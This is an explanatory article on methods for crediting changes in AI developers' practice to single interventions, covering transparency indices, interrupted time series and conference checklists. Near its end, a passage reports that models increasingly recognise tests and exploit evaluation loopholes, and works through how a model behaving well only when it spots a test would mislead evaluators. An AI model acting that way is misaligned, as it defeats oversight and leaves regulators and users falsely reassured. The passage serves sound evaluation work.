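# Attributing sector-wide changes in AI training practice to a single intervention

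## What it means to credit a change to one intervention

In policy evaluation, attribution means estimating how much of an observed change came from one cause. In AI governance, the change is usually in how developers build and test their models, and the candidate cause is a law, a standard, a voluntary pledge or a regulator's supervision. The methods are much older than AI governance, and most come from medicine and economics, where researchers use them to estimate the effects of drugs and job-training schemes.

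In October 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced that it had secured changes from ten of the biggest AI developers, which had altered how they handle personal data or had promised to (Stan, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, 2026). This is a typical claim of credit. For it to be true, the companies must have changed after the regulator engaged with them, and they must also have ended up doing something different from what they would have done had the regulator left them alone. Nobody observed what they would have done otherwise, which causes most of the difficulty in attribution.

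An *intervention* is the one law, standard, pledge or act of supervision whose effect is in question. *Training practice* is what a developer does when it builds and tests a model, including which data it filters out and how long it lets outside testers work before release. The term doesn't cover what the developer publishes about that work. In the British case, Anthropic updated a privacy policy to explain why it processes personal data at each stage of development, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. A policy can become clearer without any change in training. A *sector-wide change* is a shift in the same direction at most of the developers in the sector, so anyone who asserts one has to say which developers count. A change in the sector's average is not enough to show this, because two or three leading developers can raise the average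 while the others do nothing different.

The *counterfactual* is what developers would have done had the intervention not happened. The alternative to the intervention has to be specified precisely. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, discuss a patient, Juanita, who took 80 mg of the cholesterol drug Lipitor every day for three years and developed diabetes. She could be compared with a Juanita who took no Lipitor, took 40 mg, or stopped after two years, and each comparison answers a different question. The same choice arises with the EU's AI Act, since "without the Act" might mean a Europe with no AI law at all, or one where the duties exist but no authority can enforce them.

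Crediting a change to one intervention also requires choosing what else stays fixed in the imagined world without it. Dawid and Musio give the example of lawsuits in which US states claimed health costs from tobacco companies that had kept quiet about the dangers of smoking. Had the companies spoken up, people would have quit and lived longer, and might well have cost the health services more. The claim only makes sense if one imagines people living exactly as long as they did, but in better health. Data cannot settle this choice, because it is about which question to ask. A similar choice arises with American AI law, because Illinois passed a statute closely resembling California's. The California law looks less important if one imagines it away but keeps the Illinois law than if one assumes that Illinois would never have acted alone.

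### Potential outcomes

The usual notation for all this goes back to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments in 1923. Donald Rubin extended it in 1974 to situations where nobody ran an experiment, as *Causal Inference* (2025) recounts. It gives each developer *i* two numbers. Y<sub>i</sub>(1) is the developer's practice with the intervention in place, and Y<sub>i</sub>(0) is its practice at the same date without it. The effect on that developer is the difference:

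effect on developer *i* = Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0)

Suppose that under a new rule a developer gives outside evaluators 20 working days with a model before release, and that without the rule it would have given them 12. The rule's effect is 8 days. Someone could in principle look up the 20 but not the 12, because only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. Nobody can therefore compute the difference without further assumptions or information. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", a phrase that Athey and Imbens take up in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016).

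A researcher can estimate the average effect of an intervention without seeing both outcomes for any one unit. Ding's textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), sets out the potential outcomes as a table with one row per unit and two columns, Y(1) for the outcome with the intervention and Y(0) for the outcome without it. The researcher sees only one entry in each row. The average effect is the average of the Y(1) column minus the average of the Y(0) column, so a random sample of each column is enough to estimate it. Assigning patients to a drug or a placebo by coin toss provides those samples. But when a law covers every developer from the same day, the researcher sees all of the Y(1) column and none of the Y(0) column, and has to estimate the missing column from something else, such as data from before the law or companies outside its reach.

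The notation also requires assuming that one developer's practice does not depend on whether the rule reaches its rivals. That is a strong assumption in an industry where companies copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) shows how to drop it by letting each developer's outcome depend on which developers are exposed. With *N* developers there are 2<sup>N</sup> patterns of exposure, so ten developers give 1,024 potential outcomes for each developer instead of two. In practice researchers have to limit how outcomes can depend on the pattern, for instance by assuming that only the number of exposed rivals matters.

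### Taking an observed change apart

Claims of credit rarely start from potential outcomes. They start from a before and an after. Write Y<sub>before</sub> for average practice before the intervention and Y<sub>after</sub>(1) for what came later. Adding and subtracting the unseen Y<sub>after</sub>(0) splits the change in two:

Y<sub>after</sub>(1) − Y<sub>before</sub> = [Y<sub>after</sub>(1) − Y<sub>after</sub>(0)] + [Y<sub>after</sub>(0) − Y<sub>before</sub>]

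The difference between Y<sub>after</sub>(1) and Y<sub>after</sub>(0) is the effect. Everything else would have happened anyway, either because practice was already moving (the earlier trend) or because something unrelated came along in the meantime, such as a scandal or another country's law. That would be the full account if outsiders could see practice directly. What they see is a score, and a score also moves when the people who compile it change the questions or the list of companies. So the full identity is:

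**observed change = effect + earlier trend + other events + measurement change + change in which companies are counted**

Suppose an index rates ten developers' safety testing out of 100, and the score rises from 56 in one edition to 86 in the next, two years later. A law took effect between the two editions, and its sponsors credit it with the 30-point rise.

- In the earlier edition eight companies scored 60 and two scored 40. The later edition leaves out the two stragglers. Without them the earlier average would have been 60, so 4 points come from the changed list.
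- The compilers also rewrote the scoring. When they apply the new scoring to the eight companies' old practice, the average comes out at 72 instead of 60. That accounts for 12 points.
- Before the law, the scores of these eight had been rising by 4 points a year. Two more years at that pace bring the average to 80, which takes care of another 8.
- The actual figure is 86. The remaining 6 points belong to the law and all other events together.

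The law's effect could be smaller or larger than 6 points, because other events may have changed how much testing companies did. If a publicised accident at one company had frightened everyone into testing more, and that raised testing by 6 points, the law had no effect. If a funding squeeze had instead reduced testing by 5 points, the law raised it by 11. Any error in the other figures also changes the remainder. If the earlier trend had been 7 points a year instead of 4, the remainder would be zero.

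A smaller problem is that the sizes of some of these terms depend on the order of removal. Rescoring all ten companies before dropping the stragglers could give a figure other than 12, because the new questions may suit some companies better than others. It is sensible to choose the order before looking at the results.

### Two questions that sound alike

"Did the law work?" can mean two things. A legislator in another state who is thinking of copying it wants to know how much such a law changes practice on average. A journalist looking at a change that has already happened wants to know whether the law caused it. Dawid and Musio, following a distinction John Stuart Mill drew in 1843, call these the *effects of causes* and the *causes of effects*.

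Courts distinguish between whether something can cause an effect and whether it did so in a particular case. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, the maker of Lipitor, saying that the drug had given them diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had done so in the women whose cases the court examined. The court held that the plaintiffs had not shown that Lipitor can cause diabetes at doses of 10, 20 or 40 mg. It left that question open at 80 mg, but found that the individual claims failed regardless.

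Good evidence about an average effect does not settle whether the intervention changed what a particular developer did. Suppose we knew for certain that six out of ten developers would hire outside testers under some rule, and that four out of ten would without it. The average effect is two developers in ten. The chance that one of the six, picked at random, hired testers because of the rule is a different quantity, called the *probability of causation*. It is written Pr(Y(0) = 0 | Y(1) = 1), where Y(1) and Y(0) are the developer's outcomes with and without the rule, and each outcome is 1 for hiring and 0 for not hiring.

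If the four developers that would have hired testers anyway are all among the six that did so under the rule, the rule made the difference for two of the six, and the answer is one third. But the same averages also fit a stranger case, in which those four are exactly the ones that did not hire testers under the rule, perhaps because it let them settle for some cheaper form of compliance. In that case all six hired testers because of the rule, and the answer is one. Dawid and Musio call this range an *interval of ambiguity*. More data of the same kind will not close it, since nobody sees both outcomes for the same developer. If we assume the rule never discourages a developer from hiring testers, the answer is exactly one third. Knowing how the change came about can also narrow the range.

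Gelman (2010), in *Causality and Statistical Learning*, observes that questions about the causes of effects motivate much, perhaps most, of social science, while questions about the effects of causes are narrower and easier to answer. People often approach a "why" question by asking about the effects of several particular causes and checking whether the answers add up to what happened. The accounting identity takes a similar approach. The ICO's announcement is a claim about the causes of effects, since it concerns changes that ten named companies had already made or promised. Even a perfect estimate of the average effect of data protection supervision would not fully settle that claim.

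### Why AI is a hard case

The table lists the main interventions that people credit with changing the practices of frontier developers, which build the most capable models. The dates for the legal duties come from a reference note by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as it stood in July 2026. The Seoul entry and the months of signing for California and New York come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is the usual measure of a model's size.

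| Intervention | Agreed or signed | Applies from | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | July 2023 | Seven companies at first |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | May 2024 | 20 companies, voluntary |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | June 2024 | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Safety duties mostly above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
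| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | As California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | As California |

Several rows have more than one date, and the choice of date can change the result. If a developer rewrote its testing procedures in November 2025 because SB 53 was about to apply, a before-and-after comparison based on the date the law took effect would count that part of the law's effect as part of the earlier trend.

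The companies in the last column are few, and largely the same ones. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a January note for lab staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) wrote that California and EU law governed developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. By July, METR's updated version of the note named the same four companies and listed four sets of rules, two of which had not yet taken effect. With so few companies, chance events at individual firms do not average out. In the invented index above, the leftover 6 points could come from three of the eight companies each finishing 16 points above their expected path while the other five stayed exactly on theirs, and those three could easily have had separate reasons of their own.

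There is also no obvious group to compare them with, because each law reaches all the large developers on the same day. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice, which spells out how to comply with the Act, but it still has to show compliance by other means, so it is hardly an untreated control. Comparing places helps less than it would for a minimum wage, because a shop pays the wage set by its own state, whereas a developer can train one model and sell it everywhere. The EU's safety duties apply to any sufficiently large model deployed in the EU, wherever its developer trained it. If a company changes its training to comply with EU law, users in Texas get the changed model too.

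The rules also grew partly out of what companies were already doing. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in September 2024, then signed the lighter SB 53 a year later. Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework for legislators to use. When a law requires what leading developers already do, compliance will be high on the first day, but it will be very weak evidence of the law's effect.

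Finally, much of the relevant evidence is not public. Under the EU's code, a developer sends a detailed safety report on each new model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, but has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. In California, large developers send the state's emergency services office their summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028 and publication of a redacted copy, but METR notes that the auditors will check whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. For now, outside researchers rely mostly on what developers choose or are legally required to publish, so they can easily mistake a change in disclosure for a change in training practice.

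## Measuring training practice when the measure itself changes

One kind of indirect evidence about training practice is *disclosure*, meaning what a developer publishes about its work. Another is *behaviour*, meaning what the finished model does when tested. Practice, disclosure and behaviour can each change while the other two stay the same.

### Practice, disclosure and behaviour

Most of the big American developers promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence and found that 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing about these protections by the end of 2024. A year later, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that 8 of 13 companies described theirs. They attribute the higher figure to their own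 scoring process, which had led some companies to publish. The two lists of companies also differ. Disclosure rose, but we can't tell from this whether any company's security improved.

Disclosure can also fall without showing whether practice changed. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, but in 2025 it named no supplier. It may have changed suppliers or just stopped disclosing them.

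The reverse case is harder to spot because an unannounced change in practice leaves no document behind. A developer that quietly starts filtering dangerous biology papers out of its training data gets the same disclosure score as before. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores providers on what they disclose about changes to models after release, warns that a low score shows only a lack of publicly verifiable disclosure and is not evidence of misconduct.

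Behaviour can even move in the opposite direction from disclosure. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audits what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about how well this monitoring works. OpenAI was the first to report, as part of a standard model release, how much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning. It did so again for GPT-6 Astra, and reported a notable decline in how well monitors could use the reasoning. OpenAI therefore did well on disclosure even though its model's behaviour got worse. An outsider can't tell from either result what OpenAI had changed in training, if anything. The same safety training may also produce different behaviour when applied to a much larger model.

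Practice can also improve without visibly changing a model's behaviour. If a developer gives outside testers 20 days with a model instead of 12, and the testers find nothing new in the extra days, the released model is the same.

### A transparency index over three editions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures of AI companies that go back more than a year or two. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build on. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT compile the index by checking each company against 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses how much computing power it used for the final training run, and giving one point for each adequate disclosure.

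| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Lowest and highest | 12 and 54 | 33 and 85 | 14 and 95 |
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Who gathered the information | Index team | Companies | 7 companies; index team for the other 6 |

For the 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched the internet for what companies had published. In 2024 they kept the same indicators and the standard for each, but asked companies to write their own reports, because a search can miss information and takes researchers a lot of time (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*). Fourteen of the 19 companies they approached agreed. On average, each supplied previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators.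 This added 14.2 points to the average score, and the rest of the information did not meet the standard for a point.

Without the new information, the 2024 average would have been about 44, which leaves roughly 7 points of the 21-point rise for everything else, including new companies on the list, new models, documents that the 2023 search had missed, and anything companies had published in the meantime. Changes to the list of companies made little difference this time. The eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average, almost as much as the overall average.

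The change in disclosure was real. Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, which outsiders had not known. But the higher scores don't show that training practice changed. Three of the eight returning companies entered the same model both times. AI21 Labs gained 50 points with Jurassic-2, Meta gained 6 with Llama 2 and OpenAI gained 1 with GPT-4. Their average gain was also 19, although nearly all of it came from AI21. The companies had built these models before the first edition came out, so no change in how they trained them can explain the gains.

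Some of the new points came from companies saying a question did not apply to them. Scores on data labour (the people who write and label training data) rose from 17% to 50%, and much of the increase came from companies stating they used no outside data workers. Among the 11 companies that made no such statement, the score was 36%.

Scores on the index by Bommasani and colleagues rose from 37 to 58 in the year after the White House commitments of July 2023. The sponsors of the commitments could cite this increase, though most of it came from companies' answers to a university questionnaire. The commitments may have made companies more willing to answer, but we can't tell from the scores. Bommasani and colleagues call it "notoriously difficult" to attribute changes in corporate behaviour, and say only that their index likely contributed.

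The 2025 edition changed nearly everything at once, making some indicators stricter and others easier. Under the old standard, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as loosely as "text generation", while under the new one it had to list the capabilities it deliberately trained for. But companies now had to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and could earn a point by explaining that a supplier held the information and naming that supplier. So it's not obvious whether these changes raised or lowered scores overall.

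Fewer companies took part, too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the centre that runs the project, puts the share of companies that agreed to write a report at 30%, down from 74%. The team wrote reports for six other companies from public sources, using an AI agent to help search. The company-written reports averaged 54 points, while the team-written ones averaged 25.

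Part of that gap arises because insiders can supply facts that nobody outside could find. But companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues tried to separate these two effects using six indicators about inherently public matters, such as whether anyone can download the model's weights. On these, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. The second group does look less open, but its average is about a quarter lower on these indicators, compared with more than half lower in the original gap. But six indicators is a small number, and some were easy for every company to meet.

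The scores also depend on how much a company responds to the scoring team. After the initial scoring in 2025, companies could correct or add to the record, and the average score rose by 9.7 points in the process, with AI21 gaining 19. A company that ignores the team's emails will score lower than an equally open company that replies.

No 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues expect the next one to show more openness about training data because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of it. They aligned the 2025 indicators with the EU's template for that summary, so a company that completes the template should gain points almost automatically. Disclosure would have increased, but a comparison with 2024, when the indicators did not follow the template, would exaggerate the increase.

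### Where the 17 points went

Stanford HAI announced the 2025 results under the headline *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. That is the natural reading of the fall from 58 to 41, though the text also mentions the changed criteria. Nine companies have published scores in both editions, which allows a closer look.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
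| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** | |

To one decimal place, the overall average fell from 57.9 to 40.7. The route from one to the other has three steps:

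57.9 − 40.7 = (57.9 − 55.3) + (55.3 − 49.2) + (49.2 − 40.7) = 2.6 + 6.1 + 8.5

- Five companies dropped out after 2024. They had averaged 62.6, so leaving them out of the 2024 figure lowers it by 2.6 points.
- The nine that stayed fell by 6.1 points.
- Four companies joined in 2025: DeepSeek with 32 points, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. They pulled the 2025 average down by 8.5 points.

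Changes in the list of companies account for 11.1 points of the 17.2-point fall, almost two thirds. This part of the fall doesn't show whether any company became more secretive. xAI may have been just as closed in 2024, when it did not take part.

The 6.1-point decline is also hard to interpret because some reports had new authors. In 2024 all nine companies wrote their own, but in 2025 the team wrote those of Anthropic and Mistral. The average for the other seven fell only from 56.0 to 54.1. The rest of the decline is not necessarily an artefact, because a company may stop writing its own report as part of a retreat from openness. Mistral's 37-point fall combines the effects of a new author, new questions, a different model and a real difference in how the company released it. Its 2024 score was for Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, and its 2025 score was for Medium 3, which Mistral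 keeps closed.

For the nine companies together, the remaining problem is the new set of indicators. Laying out the four possible combinations of reports and rubrics (a rubric is the set of indicators and the standard for each) shows what is missing:

| | 2024 rubric | 2025 rubric |
|---|---|---|
| **2024 reports** | 55.3 | ? |
| **2025 reports** | ? | 49.2 |

The published figures fill only one diagonal. Call the missing score in the top row *x*, the average that the 2024 reports would have earned under the 2025 rubric. Then

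49.2 − 55.3 = (49.2 − *x*) + (*x* − 55.3)

The first bracket is the change in disclosure and the second is the change in scoring. If *x* is 45, the new rubric lowered the companies' scores by 10 points and their disclosure improved by about 4. If *x* is 60, the new rubric raised their scores by about 5 points and their disclosure fell by 11. The published averages are equally consistent with both cases, so they can't show whether disclosure rose or fell.

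Transparency rubrics can differ a lot. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes a transparency score based on 21 documentation questions drawn from the EU's AI Act. The 39 models in it averaged 64% of the available points. Two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models got 74%, whereas Llama 4 got 31% in the Stanford index. The rubrics may not explain the whole gap, since the models are different, but neither percentage is an absolute measure of Meta's openness.

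Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline. Wan and colleagues compared what the same companies wrote on the same subjects in the two years. AI21 stopped giving the size of its training data, which it had previously put at 1.2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Meta first disclosed the type and number of chips it used, and later only the type and the total hours. These are real losses of information, regardless of how the average score changed. Such losses don't always lower a company's score. AI21 lost no points when it went from listing 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips to reporting "about 1,500 processors" in a rough 60:40 split a year later.

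### Keeping a measure comparable

The cleanest way to fill in the missing scores is *double scoring* in an overlap year. When the indicators change, the team uses both sets once. For the index this would have worked as follows:

1. In 2025, send companies the old questions along with the new ones. Nine are the same in both sets, so each company would face 191 questions instead of 100.
2. Have the same people score the answers under both rubrics.
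3. For each company, subtract the old-rubric score from the new-rubric score. Both describe the same company in the same year, so only the rubric can explain the difference.
4. Use the old-rubric scores to compare 2025 with 2024, and the new-rubric scores to compare 2025 with later years.

Suppose the nine companies had averaged 52 under the old rubric in 2025. Disclosure would then have fallen by 3.3 points, from 55.3 to 52, and the new rubric would account for the other 2.8 points of the measured drop. Scoring companies under both rubrics would mean more work for them, though, and one company that declined to take part in 2025 said its team was too busy to prepare even one report.

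If nobody did this at the time, researchers can still rescore old documents. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2024) collects that year's 14 company reports, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index team publishes every indicator's score. Two people applying the 2025 rubric to the 2024 reports of nine companies would make 1,800 judgements between them, fewer than the 2,600 in the initial scoring of the 2025 edition.

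Scoring the 2024 reports under the 2025 rubric makes them look too secretive compared with the later ones, because companies answered only the questions they were asked in 2024. Nobody had asked them which protocols their AI agents support, for example, so most of the reports would score zero on that indicator even where the company would have happily answered. Scoring the 2025 reports under the 2024 rubric has the opposite bias, because those reports leave out answers to questions that the team had dropped. Doing both should give two estimates of the change in disclosure, and the true change probably lies between them. A narrower option is to rescore only the 45 indicators that have some precursor in the 2024 set.

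A *fixed panel* removes the effect of changes in the list of companies. Six companies appear in all three editions of the index, and their average scores were 35.8, 53.8 and 43.0. They gained 7 points over the two years, compared with 4 for the headline average. Without AI21, however, the panel's average rose only from 38.0 in 2023 to 38.4 in 2025. With so few companies, it is worth recalculating the average without each one in turn. A fixed panel also gets out of date. This one leaves out xAI and DeepSeek, so a study of the whole sector would need to report results for both the panel and the full list.

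Scores also depend on how strict the scorers are. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they had usually rounded up when a disclosure deserved half a point, and that they might round down in future. In 2025 the two people scoring each company initially disagreed on 138 of 1,300 judgements, or 10.6 per company. Resolving all of these strictly rather than generously would have lowered the average by 10.6 points, which is more than the whole fall among the nine companies. The risk is larger where the standards are vague. In the audit of chain-of-thought disclosures, the authors defined only the lowest and highest scores, 1 and 5, and used their own judgement for the scores in between.

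Two scorers can become stricter together, so high agreement between them doesn't rule out a change in standards. The remedy is to have new people score reports from different years in random order without knowing the dates. Someone first has to remove dates, model names and other giveaways, such as the chip generation. Even then, the style may reveal the year. In 2025 the team sent companies examples of good answers for the first time, and almost every answer from IBM followed the examples' format. It would make sense to ask the scorers to guess each report's year and check whether they were harsher on reports they believed to be recent.

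IBM may have gained some of its 31 points by learning how to fill in the form. Rescoring could not remove that part of the gain, because the report does contain better answers.

### When the tests of models change

Tests of behaviour don't rely on companies' descriptions of themselves, but they change even faster than disclosure indices. Testers replace questions once most models get them right, so a score depends on the version of the test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranks models by version 4.1.1 of an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It also notes that the scores for two leading models, Fable 5 and Sol, are for deployed systems with fallbacks. Those scores measure the product a customer gets, which may not be a single model working alone, so a company could raise its score by changing the system around a model without training anything.

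Double scoring is easier with models than with documents, because researchers can't go back and add a new question to an old report. They can run last year's models on this year's test, as long as somebody still has working copies, and see how much of a change in scores comes from the test. Models with public weights stay available for this, but a closed model may disappear when its developer retires it, so it's best to run the overlap tests before then.

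Test questions can also end up in the training data, often because they are on the internet. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can solve 60% of them without having seen them before. If 50 of the questions were in its training data and it has memorised all the answers, it gets those 50 right plus 60% of the other 150, for a total of 140, or 70%. The leak has added ten percentage points without any gain in ability. On a safety test, a leak can make a developer seem to have responded to a new rule when its model has only memorised the expected answers.

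Outsiders have little chance of correcting for this. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, 12 published results on their models' capabilities, but none adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Only AI21 and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. Without these disclosures, testers can keep some questions secret and compare scores on them with scores on the public ones. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public questions has probably seen some of them.

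The most troublesome change is in the models themselves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. It warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

A model's ability to recognise tests could mislead someone studying the effect of a law. For example, a model might break a safety rule in 10% of real situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers will see it break the rule 8% of the time. Its successor might behave the same in real use but recognise 70% of tests, so testers would see a rate of 3%. If a safety law took effect between the two releases, the drop from 8% to 3% would look like a success for the law, although users of the new model would be no safer.

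An estimate of how often each model recognises the test would help testers compare the old and new models. Running both on the same test doesn't help, since the test is a worse guide to the new model. If testers in this example knew which 70% of the tests the successor had recognised, they could look only at the other 30% and would find the same 10% as before. This works if the tests a model doesn't recognise are otherwise like the rest, which they may not be. Testers can look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but this gets harder if the reasoning becomes less useful to monitors, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra.

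## Separating an effect from a trend already under way

Even a measure defined the same way every year can mislead if practice was already changing before a rule was introduced. Suppose the share of developers that use outside testers before a release is 20%, 28%, 36% and 44% in the four years before a rule, and 55%, 66% and 77% in the three years after it. The average rises from 32% before the rule to 66% after, so the rule's sponsors could credit it with a rise of 34 points.

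Most of that rise would probably have happened without the rule. The share had been growing by 8 points a year, and the middle of the later period is 3.5 years after the middle of the earlier one, so the existing trend alone accounts for 28 of the 34 points. A before-and-after comparison assumes that the share would have stayed at its earlier average without the rule. Longer periods make the error bigger because they move the midpoints further apart.

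A better counterfactual extends the earlier trend, which gives 52%, 60% and 68% for the three years after the rule. The actual figures are 3, 6 and 9 points higher, an average of 6.

### The interrupted time series model

Health researchers call this method an *interrupted time series* and have used it to evaluate vaccines, cycle helmet laws and smoking bans. The usual model fits one line before the intervention and lets the line jump and change slope afterwards:

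**Y = b0 + b1·t + b2·D + b3·(t − T)·D + error**

Y is the outcome and t is time, here counted in years from 0. T is the year the rule starts, and D is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. In the example T is 4, and the coefficients are:

- b0 = 20, the level at the start of the series.
- b1 = 8, the earlier trend in points per year.
- b2 = 3, the immediate jump when the rule starts.
- b3 = 3, the change in slope, from 8 points a year to 11.

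The error term covers everything else that moves a year's figure off the line. It is zero here because the invented figures fit the line perfectly. The estimated effect in any year after the start is b2 + b3·(t − T), which again gives 3, 6 and 9 points.

Subtracting T in the last term changes the meaning of b2. The tutorial *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) originally printed the model with t·D instead of (t − T)·D. That version fits the example equally well, but b2 comes out as −9 because it measures the gap between the two lines in year 0, four years before the rule existed. A careless reader would conclude that the rule had initially reduced testing by 9 points. A 2020 corrigendum fixed the equation.

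The estimate depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. In the example, the earlier line reaches 100% in year 10 and can't rise further. New practices often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a rule introduced just before the quick phase will seem to have caused it. Another event around the same date may also have caused the change. *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* (Baicker and Svoronos, 2019) shows that, without a comparison group, the method is much more vulnerable to such confounding than its users often acknowledge.

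### Reproducibility checklists at AI conferences

AI research offers a rare case with a long data series from before the intervention. Conferences have started asking authors to fill in a checklist about whether their paper contains what others need to repeat the experiments. NeurIPS was the first of the five leading conferences to do so, in 2019. AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023. ICLR introduced only an optional statement, in 2022.

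Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, had a language model read all 56,800 papers from these conferences between 2014 and 2024. For each of the 52,328 papers that reported experiments, they recorded which of seven items it included. Documentation improved greatly, and the share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. Anyone comparing the first years with the last could easily credit the checklists for the rise.

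The researchers then fitted separate trend lines to each item before and after each conference introduced the checklist. For all papers together, they used 2019 as the dividing year. The table gives the slopes in percentage points per year.

| Item | All papers, 2014–2018 | All papers, 2019–2024 | NeurIPS, 2014–2018 | NeurIPS, 2019–2024 | Conferences with a higher slope afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
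| Pseudocode | −0.70 | 0.50 | −0.94 | 0.59 | 2 of 5 |
| Open code | 4.24 | 5.76 | 5.04 | 4.91 | 1 of 5 |
| Open datasets | 3.48 | 1.26 | 2.77 | 1.60 | 2 of 5 |
| Dataset splits | 2.19 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 2.10 | 1 of 5 |
| Hardware | 0.51 | 7.58 | 0.81 | 11.74 | 5 of 5 |
| Software versions | −0.38 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 1.64 | 3 of 5 |
| Experiment setup | 1.19 | 1.26 | −0.80 | 3.06 | 1 of 5 |

The trend before 2019 accounts for roughly three quarters of the rise in code sharing between 2014 and 2024. Code sharing stood at 13% in 2014 and was rising by 4.24 points a year before 2019. At that pace it would have reached about 55% by 2024, but it reached 69%. The NeurIPS checklist probably doesn't explain the rest of the rise, since the rate of increase at NeurIPS itself hardly changed.

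Seven items at five conferences make 35 pairs of slopes, and the slope was higher after the checklist in 15 of them. If higher and lower were equally likely, the expected number would be 17 or 18. The researchers ran a one-sided binomial test and found that chance alone would produce 15 or more higher slopes 84% of the time (p = 0.84). They conclude that the improvements were mostly under way before the checklists.

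Hardware is the exception, because the share of papers describing the computers used began growing faster at all five conferences, most of all at NeurIPS. The checklists probably don't explain all of this, since growth also sped up at ICLR, whose optional statement did not cover hardware. But the increase at ICLR was small, from 1.62 to 2.17 points a year, and whatever caused it would have to have been far stronger at NeurIPS to explain the increase at that conference.

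Nine of the 35 pairs concern items that the conference did not ask about. The slope rose in three of those nine, compared with 12 of the 26 pairs for items it did ask about. This small difference favours the checklists, but with so few pairs it could easily be chance.

The binomial test is fairly crude. It gives the huge change in hardware reporting at NeurIPS the same weight as a change of a third of a point elsewhere. ICML had only two years of papers after its checklist, and a line fits any two points perfectly. Open datasets had reached 91% by 2024, so their growth had to slow whether or not the checklists helped.

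A more serious limitation is that the test compares only slopes (b3 in the model above) and leaves out any immediate change in level (b2). If the invented series had gone from 44% to 60%, 68% and 76%, the rule would have produced an immediate, lasting gain of 8 points, but the slope would still have been 8 points a year both before and after it. Something like this may have happened with code at NeurIPS. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. A comparison of slopes could miss such a jump. The checklist may not have caused it, since NeurIPS introduced a policy on submitting code in the same year. So the slopes are decent evidence that checklists did not speed up improvement year after year, but weaker evidence that they had no effect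 at all.

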